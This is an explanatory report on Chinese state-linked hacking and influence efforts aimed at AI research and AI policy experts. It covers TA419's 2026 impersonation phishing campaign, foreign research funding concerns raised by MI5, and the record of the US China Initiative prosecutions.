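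| Campaign | Known targets | What the hackers wanted | Was AI research the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval research, reported in 2019 | At least 27 universities | Undersea military technology | No |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024–2025 | About a dozen universities, among more than 1,000 devices | Unknown | Only by assumption |
| UNC6508, 2023–2025 | Several medical and military research institutions | Mostly defense, with technology and medicine | Yes, as one of six subjects |
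| SugarGh0st emails, 2024 | Fewer than ten people connected to OpenAI | Probably unpublished information on generative AI | Very likely |

None of the three university campaigns is known to have focused mainly on AI. Such a campaign could exist without having been found, since universities are probably worse than companies at noticing intruders.

### The emails from TA419

In July 2026, another group targeted people who study AI policy. Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and considers it aligned with China. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), which the company publicized on October 1, describes a series of attempts to steal passwords by impersonating well-known economists and AI experts.

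Greig (2026) reports in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* that the first emails went out on July 8. They appeared to come from Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science office. The hackers later switched to the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. They invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls, neither of which existed.

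The early messages contained nothing harmful. Once someone replied, the hackers sent a link that redirected through several web addresses to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. This takes more work than sending everyone a malicious file at once, but filters have nothing to block in the first email, and people who have already replied are more likely to trust the next one.

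The hackers had tried a similar approach in February, when they posed as a senior employee of Anthropic. Stan reports that they wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude.

Fewer than ten people at a handful of organizations received the July emails. Proofpoint did not name them but said they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a center on media, technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the message was slightly "off", asked others in the field and realized it was fake, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Parker knew of one other person who had received a suspicious message in her name.

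Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, its servers and its choice of targets, which fit the usual interests of Chinese intelligence. The targets are the weakest evidence because the argument could become circular, with China's presumed interests used to identify the group and the group's activity then cited as evidence of those interests.

Some of the news coverage also got the targets or the motive slightly wrong. The headline on Greig's article says the hackers targeted AI firms, but the article describes people at universities, think tanks and law firms. Stan wrote that the choice of targets showed an interest in policy rather than a desire to steal technology. Proofpoint's conclusion allowed for both motives. It saw "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

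### Policy or technology

A policy expert can be worth hacking even without access to model weights. The expert may have a draft regulation that an official has asked for comments on, notes from a private meeting, or a good idea of which chips Washington will restrict next. American think tanks are especially useful targets because their staff often move in and out of government. A hacker who reads a former official's email may learn what current officials are thinking without breaking into a government network.

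The choice of recipients is better evidence of the hackers' interests than the fake invitations, because anyone trying to fool an AI policy expert would write about AI policy, whatever the purpose of the theft. The known recipients fit an interest in policy much better than a plan to use their accounts to send convincing emails to engineers at AI developers, and there are easier ways to reach engineers.

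Since at least 2025, TA419 has also targeted American and Japanese think tanks, defense contractors, universities and law firms. Greig reports that the group registered web domains imitating the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank in Washington), the office of Japan's defense minister, and a body that handles Japan's unofficial relations with Taiwan. The group appears to collect intelligence on foreign policy and defense in general, and to have turned to AI once it became an important part of both.

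Other Chinese groups have also timed their campaigns to diplomatic events. In July and August 2025, during US-China trade talks, a group that Proofpoint calls TA415, which overlaps with APT41, posed as the chair of the House committee on China and as the US-China Business Council. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the group wrote mainly to specialists in trade, economic policy and relations with China. According to Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025), the emails in the chair's name went to government agencies, business groups, Washington law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. In March 2026, the security firm Cisco Talos discovered a campaign against 16 organizations in eight Asian countries while investigating similar emails to Taiwanese academics, think tanks and civic groups.

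China probably seeks information about AI policy as well as AI technology, but the public cases cannot show which it wants more. TA419's July campaign and the 2024 emails to OpenAI's staff each reached fewer than ten people. Policy experts also talk to reporters, as Engler and Parker did, while companies often keep quiet about intrusions. That difference alone could make China seem more interested in policy than in technology.

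Policy information also goes out of date faster than technical knowledge. Knowledge of a training method may stay useful for a year or more, but the details of a coming export rule are of little use once the US government has announced it. An intelligence service that wants to follow policy has to collect new information repeatedly, which would produce more attempts against policy experts even if the service valued both kinds of information equally.

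TA419's campaign fits the view that political intelligence comes first better than it fits the shopping-list theory. China's technology plans call for advanced chips and new model designs, not the views of American regulators. But policy and technology are hard to separate in AI, because American export controls largely determine which chips Chinese developers can buy.

### Research money from abroad

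A foreign state can also learn about university research by paying for it. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, reportedly warned about an institute with links to China that was funding British research on AI and cybersecurity. In April 2024 Ken McCallum, then the head of MI5, had already briefed the leaders of Britain's top research universities on the threat from foreign states.

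A sponsor can suggest the subject of the research, read progress reports before publication and get to know the doctoral students, all without stealing anything. Cybersecurity research is particularly sensitive because a method for finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

But foreign sponsorship is an ordinary part of academic life, and universities have sometimes been slow to decide what they will accept. Oxford took money from Huawei for years before it suspended new donations and research contracts in January 2019. An institute's "links to China" could mean anything from control by an intelligence service to a few Chinese donors. A warning from MI5 shows that the service is worried, and universities should take that seriously, but it does not establish that anyone has broken a law or that research reached the Chinese state.

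### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried using prosecutions to police contacts between its universities and China. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to combat economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Demers, who called Made in China 2025 a "roadmap to theft", led it. The program covered intelligence officers such as Xu Yanjun, but later also included many academics who had not disclosed a Chinese grant or job to their university or a funding agency.

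In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published an analysis of 77 cases it had identified. Only about a quarter included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. The low conviction rate is partly misleading, since some defendants were hackers in China whom American police could not arrest. The small share of cases with espionage or theft charges is more damaging to a program the department had presented as a response to spying.

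Several of the best-known cases against academics failed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first to go to trial. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to report the ties at issue. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

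A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of tax offenses and of making false statements about his part in the Thousand Talents Program. The convictions did not involve passing secrets to China. In 2025 he took a post at a Tsinghua University campus in Shenzhen.

The department ended the program in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who had succeeded Demers, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice. But he thought grouping the cases under one name had created the impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Critics wanted the department to admit more. Supporters still think the underlying threat was real. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar program, but it did not become law.

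Undisclosed ties can hide a conflict of interest, and a university cannot assess a risk it doesn't know about. But leaving a tie off a grant form is poor evidence of spying, especially when the research is meant for publication. Investigators who treat nondisclosure as spying will waste time on harmless professors and may miss an intruder on the university's server.

The program also frightened people who had done nothing wrong. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022 and published the results in 2023. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. These figures could overstate the fear, because people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond.

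The United States has more to lose in AI than in most fields. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Those who move to China take their experience with them, usually legally. Chinese universities also offer good pay and laboratories, so fear of prosecution cannot explain every departure.
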